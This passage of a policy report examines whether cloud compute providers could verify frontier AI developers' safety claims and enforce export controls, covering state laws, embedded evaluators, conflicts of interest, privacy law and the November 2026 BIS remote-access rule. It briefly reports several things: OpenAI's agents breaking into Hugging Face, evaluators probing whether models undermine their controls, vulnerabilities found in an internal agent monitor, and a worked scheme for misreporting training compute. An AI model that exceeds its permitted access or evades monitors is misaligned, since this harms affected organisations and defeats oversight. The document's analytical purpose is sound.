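New York requires every frontier developer to report incidents and publish transparency reports, but only those with annual revenue above $500 million have to register and publish a safety framework. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) notes that the incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so outsiders may never see them. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company at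 the revenue threshold, the maximum first penalty would be 0.2% of a year's revenue.

The EU has the most flexible threshold. The Center for Data Innovation points out that the European Commission can change it as algorithms and hardware improve. The Commission can also use benchmarks and other indicators to apply the rules to a model that falls below the threshold. This partly answers the objection about distillation, if officials know about the smaller model.

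In the European Act's rules on general-purpose models, "providers" are the companies that supply the models. The rules put no direct duty on companies that rent out chips, but they do affect these companies indirectly. A developer whose model is above the threshold must protect both the model and its physical infrastructure. If the developer rents its chips, it needs the data centre's help to do this, so it has to negotiate security terms with the data centre. Summaries of the state laws by Mondaq and The Paypers mention no duty on compute providers, but they may have left something out.

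California came close to regulating data centres as well as AI developers. SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have made data centres check the identity of customers who bought enough compute to train a covered model, according to *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, in Ball's newsletter Hyperdimensional. SB 53 did not include those checks.

A more basic limit of the state laws is that they mostly require developers only to state what they will do about safety and then do it. In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, the advocacy group ARI complains that no law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risk. This criticism fits the state laws better than the European Act, which requires developers of the largest models to assess and reduce serious risks. The American Enterprise Institute, a research institute that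 generally favours light regulation, defends the states' approach in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). It considers compulsory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up.

### Which developer statements a provider could confirm

Supporters of the cloud proposal say that it would complement laws like these. Whether it would depends on what a developer has to report.

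A provider could help most by confirming that a training run took place, how large it was and when it happened. The RAISE Act does not name the companies it covers, so a developer has to recognise that it has crossed 10^26 operations and come forward. If New York officials suspected that an unregistered company had crossed that threshold, they could use a provider's billing records to calculate the most operations the company could have performed on that provider's chips. A maximum below 10^26 would clear the company for those chips, and a much higher one would justify further questions. A provider could also check much of what European developers must document about training compute and training time. Laws that place duties on developers have no comparable way of finding a company that stays silent, unless an employee speaks up.

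A cloud provider would have more trouble checking a developer's test results. Suppose a developer reports that its model refused 98 of 100 requests for help with a biological weapon. The provider may know that the developer's chips were busy that day, but it would not know what the requests said, whether the testers made a serious effort to get around the refusals, or whether the developer ran the test five times and reported the best result.

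Safeguards are just as hard to confirm. A developer may say that it runs every public request through a filter for dangerous content, or that it monitors the agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) its staff use internally. A cloud provider with access only to ordinary usage records could not tell whether the filter was on, let alone whether it worked.

Data centre records cannot answer some safety questions. For example, even a complete record of Anthropic's computing would not have revealed the problems that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, identified in part of a risk report Anthropic issued in February 2026. METR (2026) did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its model, and METR criticised the survey's sample size and framing. It also thought the argument overlooked a way in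 which AI could speed up AI research.

### Auditors and embedded evaluators

The alternative is to send independent auditors or evaluators into the AI company. An auditor usually checks the company's conduct against a written standard. An embedded evaluator works inside the company for weeks or months, with access to its systems and staff, and can look for problems that no standard mentions. Illinois will require independent compliance audits from 2027, but embedded evaluators so far depend on developers' voluntary promises.

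Anthropic promised in September 2026 to bring in evaluators with access similar to an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would do the same. The two promises have had different results so far.

In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR had started work. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and about the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings on risk, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR can object to publicly. Other evaluators have less favourable terms. For example, SecureBio, which studies biological risks, still needs Anthropic's approval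 to publish.

OpenAI followed in November with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo has a team of six inside the company for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine the controls on them. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak to freely. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, reports that Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may, however, disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained to NPR that none of the assessors could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*). OpenAI replied that no standards for such evaluations exist yet and that it expects to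 deepen the relationships over time.

These terms matter because staff often know where the problems are. OpenAI dismissed three employees in the autumn of 2026, and two of them believe it was because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. OpenAI disputes this and says they broke its rules on sensitive information. One of the two says former colleagues are now afraid to speak, which would make any evaluation less useful, whatever the reason for the dismissals.

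Financial ties can compromise evaluators too. Anthropic named Accenture, a consulting company, as its first embedded evaluator and pays for the work directly. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developer. Cloud providers have the same conflict on a larger scale.

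Better access would not remove every difficulty, because the science of testing AI models is immature. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR that it is very hard to learn how a model will behave outside a test (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026). Time can also be short. Three outside researchers who investigated the July 2026 break-in at the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents had six days on site, and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents whose judgement they considered much worse than a human researcher's, according to Mother Jones (*OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all*, 2026).

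Still, evaluators have found problems that no compute provider could have. In October 2026, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood had spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents and had discovered several new vulnerabilities.

An evaluator with access to a developer's internal systems might also be able to confirm a training run when the developer owns its data centres and there is no outside provider to ask. Google, Meta and SpaceXAI signed a White House accord in September 2026 that commits them to working with an independent auditor or evaluator, but it is voluntary and the government cannot enforce it.

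## The case against giving large cloud companies this role

Amazon, Microsoft and Google own shares in AI developers they host, earn a lot of money from them and train competing models. Critics see the concentration of AI computing in a few companies as the problem and think asking those companies to police AI development would make it worse. They expect the companies to treat their partners more leniently than their rivals. Privacy advocates add that the government would receive customer records it has no right to see.

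### What the providers have at stake

Microsoft's dealings with OpenAI show how much of a cloud company's revenue can depend on one developer. In the quarter to September 2026, Microsoft took in $10 billion under its agreements with OpenAI, almost 11% of its revenue, according to Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026). Bishop (2026) points out in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* that this was more than Microsoft made from Xbox, from search and advertising, or from Windows PC licences and Surface devices. In the year to June, OpenAI had brought Microsoft $24.1 billion, about 7% of the $331.8 billion in total revenue that Microsoft (2026) reported.

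Some of this money is a share of OpenAI's revenue, reportedly 20%, rather than payment for compute, and Microsoft does not disclose how much comes from each. But OpenAI agreed in October 2025 to buy another $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft also owned 24% of OpenAI at the end of September 2026, so it would lose as both a supplier and a shareholder if it stopped an OpenAI training run.

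Microsoft would also have to keep paying for its data centres. In June 2026, it had $194.1 billion in purchase commitments, mainly for data centres, and owed $443.5 billion in lease payments on data centres, equipment and offices. These sums cover its whole business. While chips are scarce, Microsoft could probably rent OpenAI's machines to another customer, but in a slump it might not find one and would still have to pay for them.

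Amazon and Google have similar ties to Anthropic. The best public account of them is *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) by the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law and ordered the companies to supply confidential documents. By January 2025, Amazon had reportedly invested $8 billion in Anthropic and Google $2.55 billion, both for non-voting shares. Amazon's exposure is much larger than that $8 billion, since Epoch AI puts the capital cost of the New Carlisle data centre alone at almost five times that amount.

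The partnership agreements also required developers to spend a large part of the investment on their partner's cloud, which FTC staff call circular spending. A provider that invests a billion dollars gets much of it back as revenue and keeps the shares. Some agreements also gave the provider exclusive rights, a right to be consulted or a possible seat on the board.

The partners learn a lot about each other too. At least one provider could see how many customers its partner had and how the partner's weekly revenue was changing. Another document described a partnership as a way to see, years in advance, what infrastructure AI would need. At least one provider had access to the outputs of its partner's models and planned to train its own models on them.

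A cloud company that invests in a developer or collaborates with it may learn enough through that relationship to recognise a false report, which a regulator might find useful. But the same relationship gives the company a reason to keep quiet. Developers would also bargain harder over what they shared with the company if they expected the information to reach the government.

Some people think the FTC made too much of these arrangements. Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, dissented from part of the staff report, and another commissioner joined him. The Lexington Institute's *FTC Investigates AI Collusion* called it a "nothing-burger". The staff say they did not assess whether anyone had broken the law, and their documents go only to September 2024. These are fair points about competition law, but they matter less to the chokepoint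 proposal because a legal investment can still make the investor a poor inspector.

The conflict can also push a provider to be too strict. All three cloud companies develop their own models, so each may have to check a direct competitor. It could delay the competitor's cluster over paperwork, or treat an ambiguous pattern of chip use as suspicious when it would have ignored the same pattern in a partner's account. The problem extends beyond the hyperscalers, since SpaceXAI, which rents capacity to Anthropic at Colossus 1, is in the same position.

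### Remedies for the conflict of interest

Heim and colleagues, who support the proposal, acknowledge that closely linked providers and developers have "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting", because both make money when the developer advances quickly. They suggest more outside scrutiny, a whistleblower scheme, licences for providers and rules to keep providers sufficiently independent of their customers.

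Outside scrutiny could include spot checks and a registry of advanced chip sales. A registry would make it hard to hide a whole cluster, but lying about how the chips were used would be much easier. Suppose a provider gives a developer 100,000 H100s for 100 days. At a third of their peak rate in 16-bit arithmetic, the chips would perform about 2.9 × 10^26 operations. If the two companies falsely claimed that three quarters of this work was inference for the developer's users, the reported training would be about 7 × 10^25 operations, below a threshold of 10^26. Inspectors could confirm from the registry that the chips existed and from the electricity bill that they were busy, but neither record would show how much of the work was training. To find that out, they would need the provider's detailed technical records and some assurance that nobody had altered them.

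Still, the companies would run a risk if they lied about total use. A publicly listed provider uses its billing records to prepare its accounts, and its auditors check them. If it reported fewer chip-hours to the AI regulator than to investors, the two sets of figures would not match. Total use is therefore the most trustworthy thing that a provider with a conflict of interest can report, and the type of work is the least trustworthy.

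Whistleblowers could help with the second problem. Disguising a large training run would probably involve engineers at both companies, and any of them might report it. But many would own shares that would lose value if they did. They might also fear for their jobs, particularly after OpenAI's disputed dismissals in the autumn of 2026. A whistleblowing scheme would therefore need to give them strong protection and perhaps rewards. It would also be unpredictable, so it is better as a supplement to inspection than as a substitute.

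A licence would give the regulator a serious penalty, but a hyperscaler also runs computers for hospitals, banks and government departments. Nobody would believe a regulator's threat to close all of Azure over one false report. Heim and colleagues also suggest making access to cutting-edge chips depend on compliance, which seems more practical. A government could stop a provider from buying new AI accelerators without switching off anyone's existing service. It could also license particular AI sites and leave the rest of the cloud business alone.

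Separating cloud providers from AI developers would go furthest. Heim and colleagues mention limiting the partnerships through competition law, and point to industries that restrict how the owner of a platform may do business on it. If Microsoft had to sell its shares in OpenAI, it would no longer profit from OpenAI's growth as an owner. But it would still depend on OpenAI's business, and the $250 billion contract gives it plenty of reason to avoid a dispute. Removing that incentive would mean capping how much of a provider's revenue could come from one developer, which is difficult when a single training cluster costs billions of dollars.

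Google is a harder case because its cloud and its Gemini models belong to the same company. Separation would mean breaking up Google, or at least putting its data centres in a subsidiary with its own management and accounts. A subsidiary might keep cleaner records, but its managers would still work for the owner of Gemini.

Inspection by someone with no stake in either company therefore looks like the most important remedy, and the others mainly make inspection easier. One attraction of the proposal was that governments would save effort by relying on companies that already run the machines, but they would save less because they would need their own skilled inspectors to check those companies. The saving might still be worthwhile, since there are fewer large providers than developers. It would be smallest where the provider and developer are the same company or close partners, as they are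 for much frontier work.

### Whether the rules would strengthen the largest firms

A second objection is that the rules would make it harder to compete with the hyperscalers. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC when it published the staff report, said in an FTC statement that partnerships by large technology companies can lock customers in and deprive start-ups of what they need to build AI. The staff found some evidence of shortages. In 2023, one provider wrote internally that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups that needed chips for short periods and could not sign long contracts. Another internal document contained a complaint that a few large customers were using a disproportionate share of scarce chips at steep discounts.

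These documents show that scarce chips went to large customers, but they don't show that any provider withheld chips to protect a partner. The FTC staff raise that possibility as something to watch. A compliance duty would make such withholding harder to detect. Today, a provider that wants to turn away its partner's rival needs a commercial excuse, but under the new rules it could say it was still checking the rival's ownership.

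Customers who dislike how a provider treats them may find it hard to leave. The OECD notes that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta design their own AI chips, and that companies have typically offered such chips only through their own clouds. A developer that has adapted its software to Amazon's Trainium would have to redo much of that work to use Nvidia's chips elsewhere. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority concluded in July 2025 that competition in cloud services was not working well, partly because fewer than 1% of customers changed provider in a year. Its inquiry group recommended further investigations that could lead to special rules for Amazon and Microsoft.

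The British finding is mostly about ordinary businesses, and frontier developers have more choice of provider. Anthropic gets compute from Amazon, Google and SpaceXAI, and OpenAI buys it from Microsoft and Oracle. Developers this large can bargain with several providers at once, so a hyperscaler would find it hard to use compliance checks to lock them in. A younger company trying to train its first frontier model has much less bargaining power.

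Compliance costs could also favour large providers over small ones. Suppose a full programme of identity checks, record keeping and reporting costs $20 million a year. That is less than 0.1% of the $33.2 billion in revenue Azure made in a single quarter of 2026, but 4% of the annual revenue of a specialist AI cloud that makes $500 million a year. The specialist might turn away frontier customers to avoid the expense, which would send them back to the hyperscalers.

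Heim and colleagues reply that they expect the effect on competition to be limited, because their rules would cover only providers able to support very large-scale AI work and customers whose jobs cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars or more. They also say that the competition questions need fuller analysis. Their reply seems right for the great majority of small clouds and start-ups, which would never come near the threshold.

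This argument is less convincing for a specialist that hosts one or two frontier developers, because the rules would cover that company, and it is the kind of competitor the hyperscalers most need. The cost still looks bearable. A customer that rents 50,000 chips for 100 days would pay about $240 million at an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour. A cost of $20 million is a noticeable part of that, but outside firms that serve several providers could do much of the work, and a government could pay for common software.

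The information providers would collect may be a more serious concern than the cost. Developers would have to declare their training plans to their provider, and a hyperscaler with its own models would like to know when a competitor is about to start a very large run. It can already infer some of this from the competitor's chip order, and the FTC warned that providers might use what they learn from partners to develop competing products.

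Governments could limit the additional information fairly easily. The developer could send its detailed declaration straight to the regulator and give the provider only a receipt. The regulator would then compare the declaration with the provider's usage records. A provider could also keep its compliance staff apart from its sales and research teams, as some banks separate staff who hold confidential information from traders. However, outsiders would have to trust the provider to enforce this separation.

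Strict licensing would give the regulator more control over a provider that might lie, but would also make it harder for new providers to enter the market. Large companies often get licences more easily than small ones and usually have more influence over the conditions, which may be one reason to be wary of Microsoft's support for licensing. A regulator could reduce these advantages by publishing fixed technical requirements and setting a deadline for its decisions.

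### Customer records and the Stored Communications Act

In early 2024, the US Department of Commerce proposed a rule that would have made cloud companies identify foreign customers and report some of those customers' AI training. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American civil liberties group, objected on privacy grounds in *Department of Commerce “Know Your AI Customer Rule” Must Protect Privacy*, arguing that the reporting duty conflicted with the Stored Communications Act.

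The Act, which Congress passed in 1986, limits when companies that store or process data for the public may give customer records to the government. According to CDT, providers may not disclose details such as a customer's email address, telephone number and card number to the government without a subpoena or other legal process. The proposed rule would have required providers to disclose such details as soon as they knew a transaction could lead to the training of a large model with potential for malicious cyber activity. CDT thought this wording was vague enough to cover many models.

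CDT asked the department to drop the reporting duty, limit it to companies outside the Act or explain how the duty could be reconciled with the Act. It also objected to the amount of information that providers would have to collect and keep, including the internet address and time of every visit to a foreign customer's account. Providers would also have had to ask Americans for proof of their status to find out which customers were foreign. CDT did support the rule's general aim of helping the government prevent malicious use of American computing infrastructure.

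Heim and colleagues propose narrower checks that cover only frontier AI work, noting that the department's plan to identify all foreign customers had drawn criticism over privacy and effectiveness. They would also let providers keep most records to themselves and report only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. These limits address most of CDT's complaint about collecting too much data on too many people.

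It does not settle the legal question, because if the Act requires legal process for a report about a thousand customers, it also requires it for a report about one. An agency cannot override a statute with a rule, so supporters would probably have to ask Congress for a new exception.

Providers might instead rely on consent, since the Act lets them disclose records when the customer agrees, and a government could tell them to put such an agreement in their contracts. A court might then have to decide whether that consent is meaningful when every large provider demands it. The law may also treat a private site differently from an ordinary cloud, because the Act concerns services offered to the public. A developer with a whole data centre built for it could therefore have less protection than a customer renting one chip from a public cloud. Developers could avoid much of the problem by reporting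 for themselves, but the government would then lose the independent source that the proposal is supposed to provide.

Privacy advocates have another reason to worry about records. Even if a provider keeps them without reporting them, the government can demand them for other purposes. Heim and colleagues point out that in 2022 the US government used its foreign intelligence powers to order Microsoft to provide access to at least 42,000 accounts. They hope that confidential computing will eventually protect customers by making it impossible for a provider to hand over their data. That would help protect model weights and training data, but a provider would still know the customer's name and how many chips it had rented.

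The word "surveillance" overstates the intrusion on frontier developers, because they are large companies and governments already ask them for much of the same information directly. But a government might later lower the threshold or add new purposes, and the identity checks and reporting channels would already be in place. A statute could reduce this risk by listing the permitted uses of the records and setting a date for their destruction.

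### Who could appeal a wrongful cut-off

Wrongly cutting off a customer can do damage within hours, whereas wrongly reporting one causes embarrassment and legal costs. A developer using 50,000 chips would lose about $2.4 million of computing time a day at $2 per chip-hour. If an appeal took two weeks, it would lose almost $34 million, and the provider might have given the chips to another customer by then. Cutting off inference would be worse, because the developer's own customers would lose service at once.

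Heim and colleagues say enforcement should come with a process for appeal and corrective action. They also want formal rules about when developers may have large amounts of compute, and a clear division of authority between government and industry. They do not say who would hear an appeal or whether the chips would keep running in the meantime.

The developer's legal options would depend on who decided to cut it off. If a regulator ordered the cut-off, the developer could challenge the order in court and demand the regulator's reasons. If the provider acted under its own terms of service, the developer could usually sue only for breach of contract, and cloud contracts tend to give providers broad rights to suspend accounts. American constitutional guarantees of fair procedure generally bind the government, not private companies enforcing their own terms.

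A developer might be worst off if the provider acts under a new AI law. Such a law would probably protect providers that act in good faith, which could leave a wrongly accused developer with nobody to sue, because the provider would rely on that protection and the government would say that the decision was the provider's.

A better arrangement would let the provider pause a training run only for a short period, perhaps 72 hours, while a regulator decided what to do next. Developers regularly save copies of a model during training, so a brief pause would delay the work but need not destroy it. The regulator would have to take responsibility for any longer suspension, and the developer could appeal. The provider could still act immediately if a running model was causing serious harm.

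### How providers have used their power to refuse service

Cloud companies have cut off controversial customers before. In January 2021, after the attack on the US Capitol, Amazon suspended Parler, a social network popular with American conservatives, with about a day's notice. Amazon said that over several weeks it had reported to Parler 98 posts that encouraged violence, and that Parler had no effective way to deal with such material. The posts were public, so Amazon did not need to search private data for its evidence.

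Parler sued, claiming among other things that its contract entitled it to 30 days' notice. A federal judge refused to order Amazon to restore the service while the case continued. Parler was offline for about five weeks and then returned with another hosting company. The episode shows that a provider can act quickly and that a court may do little to stop it. It is weaker evidence about AI because a social network can run on ordinary servers that many companies rent out, while a frontier developer needs tens of thousands of scarce chips.

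Microsoft's investigation of an Israeli military unit's use of its cloud is closer to the checking that supporters of the AI proposal have in mind. In August 2025, the Guardian and two Israeli publications, +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, an intelligence unit, was using Azure to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. The company hired outside lawyers to investigate, and in September it disabled some storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry.

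Microsoft said it had examined its own business records and had not looked at the customer's content. Those records supported parts of the press reports, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands. The company already had this information but acted only after journalists explained what the storage was for. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved its data out of the country within days of the first article, well before Microsoft cut off the service.

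This is encouraging evidence that ordinary usage records can help confirm a specific allegation, but it gives less reason to expect a provider to discover a violation without a tip. In both cases the company also acted under its own terms and under heavy public pressure, and no regulator told it what standard to apply. Critics could reasonably ask how many similar customers escaped attention because no journalist wrote about them.

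Neither Parler nor Unit 8200 was a frontier developer, and neither is known to have brought its provider anything close to the $10 billion that Microsoft received from OpenAI in one quarter. To stop a partner's training run, a provider would have to put a disputed safety rule ahead of a large part of its income. It would be more likely to do so on a regulator's order than on its own, especially if the order also bound every other provider, so that the developer could not move its business to one of them.

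## The case for using cloud providers to keep computing power from rival states

Since October 2022, American companies have generally needed a licence to sell advanced AI chips to China. Chinese developers that could not buy the chips could still rent them in data centres abroad, and some did. Many American officials and members of Congress therefore want compute providers to identify their foreign customers and limit how much compute some of them can use. Their main concern is which countries' companies can train advanced AI, whereas Heim and colleagues worry about how carefully any developer trains it.

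### Why renting undermines a ban on sales

A developer can send its data and code to a distant data centre over the internet, train a model on rented chips there and download the weights. With 10,000 rented H100s in Malaysia, it can train the same model as with 10,000 of its own in Shanghai. Michael Lawler, a Republican congressman, told Congress that cloud access gave China "a real tool to sidestep" American controls, according to Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech*.

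Trade patterns fit his account. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of advanced American chips as the controls on China tightened. Smugglers probably took some of those chips on to China, so the import figures cannot show how much compute Chinese companies rented. The best-known provider is Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents chips in Southeast Asian data centres to Chinese customers and is also suspected of diverting chips to China. Megaspeed told reporters that its business is lawful and that it has hired outside lawyers to investigate, according to NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026).

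Kraakman's condition that penalties must fail to deter the wrongdoer is easier to meet for foreign developers than for domestic ones, because an American fine is little threat to a Chinese developer with no American assets. American regulators do have a lot of leverage over a data centre operator in Malaysia that needs American suppliers for its next chips. The operator's task is also simpler than it would be with domestic developers, because it has to know who controls a customer and how many chips the customer can use, but mostly does not have to work out what the customer is training.

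Egan and Heim point out that a provider keeps control of a chip it rents out, which complicates the argument. A government that expects Chinese developers to get compute somewhere might therefore prefer them to rent it from a company it can influence. But cutting off a customer comes too late if the customer has already downloaded a finished model, and a government cannot order a cut-off unless it knows who the customer is. So even people who would allow some renting have reason to want customer checks.

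### Reports to the government, 2023 to January 2025

The first federal measures combined safety with national security. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the government demand information from industry. Developers training a model with more than 10^26 operations had to report to the government their plans, the results of their safety tests and how they protected the model's weights. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23 operations.

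The order also required anyone who acquired, built or possessed a computing cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations a second to report its location and total computing power. That is about 50,000 H100 chips at their peak 8-bit rate. A cloud company had to report such a cluster no matter who was using it. But it did not have to report what an American customer trained there, because that duty fell on the customer.

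The order told the Department of Commerce to make cloud companies report foreigners who used their services to train large models that could help with cyberattacks. In January 2024, the department proposed a rule to do this. Rapa and Evans (2024) explain in *U.S. Department of Commerce Publishes Proposed Rule* that it would have applied to American providers of "infrastructure as a service", the legal term for rented computing, and to their foreign resellers. Each provider would have needed a written programme for identifying foreign customers and their real owners, and would have had to make its resellers do the same. Commerce could also have barred or restricted accounts held by particular foreigners or from particular countries.

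The Center for Democracy and Technology opposed this proposal on privacy grounds. The proposal was based partly on an order that President Trump signed in January 2021, so the idea of checking foreign cloud customers had support in both parties.

In September 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, proposed permanent rules for the reports on domestic training. Companies would have told BIS every quarter about any training run above 10^26 operations, or any computing cluster above 10^20 operations a second, that they had under way or planned for the next six months. BIS would then have sent them questions about security and safety testing, which they would have had 30 days to answer. BIS expected no more than 15 companies to exceed the thresholds.

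President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Neither proposal appears to have become a final rule. The 2021 order stayed in place, so Commerce would not need a new order to return to identifying foreign customers, but the revocation removed the basis for requiring reports on domestic training.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration had published a much more ambitious export rule five days before it left office. The AI Diffusion Rule required a licence to export advanced chips anywhere in the world, with easier terms for close allies and limits on how much computing power most other countries could receive. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, the rule was meant to keep advanced AI away from malicious actors while supplying buyers who accepted certain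 safety and security measures. Most of its requirements were due to take effect on 15 May 2025.

Small orders needed no licence. A customer could receive chips with up to 26.9 million TPP a year, which the White House described as roughly 1,700 advanced GPUs. TPP, or total processing performance, is how American export controls measure a chip's computing power. According to a summary on the legal site JD Supra, the buyer had to certify that it would follow the terms, and the supplier had to notify BIS before sending 3.2 million TPP or more, about 200 H100s.

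The data-centre authorisation was the part most relevant to cloud companies. A company that BIS had approved in advance could receive large numbers of chips abroad without a licence for each shipment. In return, it had to meet standards for cybersecurity, physical security and staff vetting, file regular reports, and accept visits from American officials. The standards included FedRAMP High, the US government's strictest security standard for cloud systems that handle unclassified data. An American provider with the broadest authorisation also had to keep at least half of its AI computing in the United States, and no more than 7% in any one country outside the group of close allies.

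These conditions were close to what Heim and colleagues wanted from a security rule, because a provider had to protect its data centres to get chips. But the authorisation applied to exports, so a cloud company that built only in the United States would not have needed it.

The rule also controlled the weights of the most advanced models, unless the developer had published them. This would have made it harder for a Chinese company to train such a model through a foreign cloud, since the company would want to transfer the weights to China afterwards.

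The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents chip makers, objected that the government had written the rule without formal industry consultation and had relied on poor data (SIA, 2025). It also called BIS's claim that the vast majority of AI technology would be unaffected "simply incorrect". The objection to the rule's breadth has some force, because a worldwide licence requirement affects many buyers with no connection to China, though the association's members make money from selling chips abroad and could be expected to oppose limits on sales.

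In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. When CustomsMobile, a trade information service, checked the regulations in August 2026, its copy still contained instructions for applicants whose destination had a limit on computing power. In November 2026, BIS removed the rule, including the data-centre authorisation and the control on model weights, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

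### Selling to China and a bill on remote access

In January 2026, the Trump administration made it easier to sell some chips to China. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allowed officials to consider applications for chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case. Because a buyer can pass computing power on to someone else, the conditions included checks on the buyer's own customers to prevent unauthorised remote access to the chips. These checks depend on work inside China, where American officials have little ability to inspect.

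After the changes of November 2026, BIS still reviews applications to send certain lower-performance chips to China case by case, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). This policy is hard to reconcile with the argument for controlling rentals. A Chinese company with a licence could own H200s permanently, whereas if it rented them abroad, an outside provider could switch them off.

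Congress was also considering a bill to address the rental problem, the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS clear authority over remote use of controlled technology through cloud services. *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access* (Li, 2026) reports that the House of Representatives passed it by an overwhelming majority in mid-January 2026. The bill had not become law when BIS acted on its own in November, and it will lapse unless both chambers pass it before this Congress ends in early January 2027.

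### How the November 2026 rule works

BIS announced the interim final rule "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors" on 15 November 2026, and it took effect four days later. Companies must obey an interim final rule while the agency collects comments and considers changes. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives 19 January 2027 as the deadline for comments.

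The announcement by BIS (2026) credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing and directing the rule. Commerce had been under pressure, and the Treasury Secretary had said that it was late to restrict chip exports to Megaspeed. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) interprets the unusual authorship as a sign of disagreement within the government about whether to issue the rule.

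Under the rule, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips or servers to a foreign data centre if it knows that the data centre gives companies from certain countries access to more than 12 million "aggregate TPP". The countries are Macau and 22 states under American arms embargoes, including China, Russia and Iran. A company counts as coming from one of them if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered there, so a Chinese company cannot avoid the rule by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore.

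A chip's TPP is its peak number of operations a second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it processes. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, or about half as many 16-bit operations, so its TPP is 15,832 in both cases. Aggregate TPP is the sum over a group of chips, and The National Law Review calculates that 758 H100s exceed the threshold. It takes 223 of Nvidia's newer B300s, which fit in four server racks.

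Suppose a Malaysian company owns 5,000 H100s and rents 700 of them to a Chinese developer. The rented chips total about 11.1 million TPP, which is low enough for the company to buy more servers without a licence under this part of the rule. If the developer then asks for 100 more chips, its access would rise to about 12.7 million TPP. BIS treats that change of use as a transfer of the chips, even though they have not moved. The Malaysian company must therefore have a licence before it makes the change, whether or not it had any part in the original import. Going ahead without one breaks American export law, and suppliers who know about the arrangement then need licences to send the company anything more.

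BIS also anticipated that operators might split work between buildings, so the threshold applies across "linked data centres", meaning sites whose networks let them share resources and balance work. An operator with 500 chips for a Chinese customer in each of two connected sites is therefore above the threshold. The definition would not obviously catch a developer that rented 500 chips from each of two unrelated companies. It is also unclear whether an operator must add together the chips it rents to different Chinese customers, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026). If it must, eight customers with 100 H100s each would be enough to meet the threshold.

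### Customers' customers and companies that will not answer

A Chinese company could ask someone else to rent the chips for it, so the rule also covers indirect access. A licence may be needed even when the data centre's customer is from an unrestricted country, if that customer trains models for a Chinese company, helps to train them or supplies it with models. The condition on supplying models is very broad and, read literally, could affect a Singaporean start-up that rents a large cluster and supplies its finished model to a business in Shanghai. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expect some data centres to renegotiate their contracts so that customers must disclose whom they serve.

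For other kinds of AI regulation, the most important part of the rule is how it treats a lack of information. Export law often depends on what a company knows, and "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable. Under BIS's general guidance, *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732*, a company looks for "red flags", or warning signs, and has to investigate any it finds. If it finds none, it can usually rely on what its customer has told it.

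The November rule also requires a supplier to ask a foreign data centre how it checks its customers and whether companies or people from the restricted countries own or control any of them. If the data centre refuses or cannot answer, that is a red flag. Unless the supplier resolves it before the sale, BIS presumes that the supplier knew about a restricted use and needed a licence. Ignorance, which protected CompuServe in its libel case, would not protect either company here.

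A safety law could copy this idea by presuming that a large training run exceeds the threshold if the developer will not disclose its size. But the presumption does not guarantee a true answer. A shell company can give its data centre a false list of owners, which the data centre can pass to its supplier in good faith.

### Deadlines and exemptions

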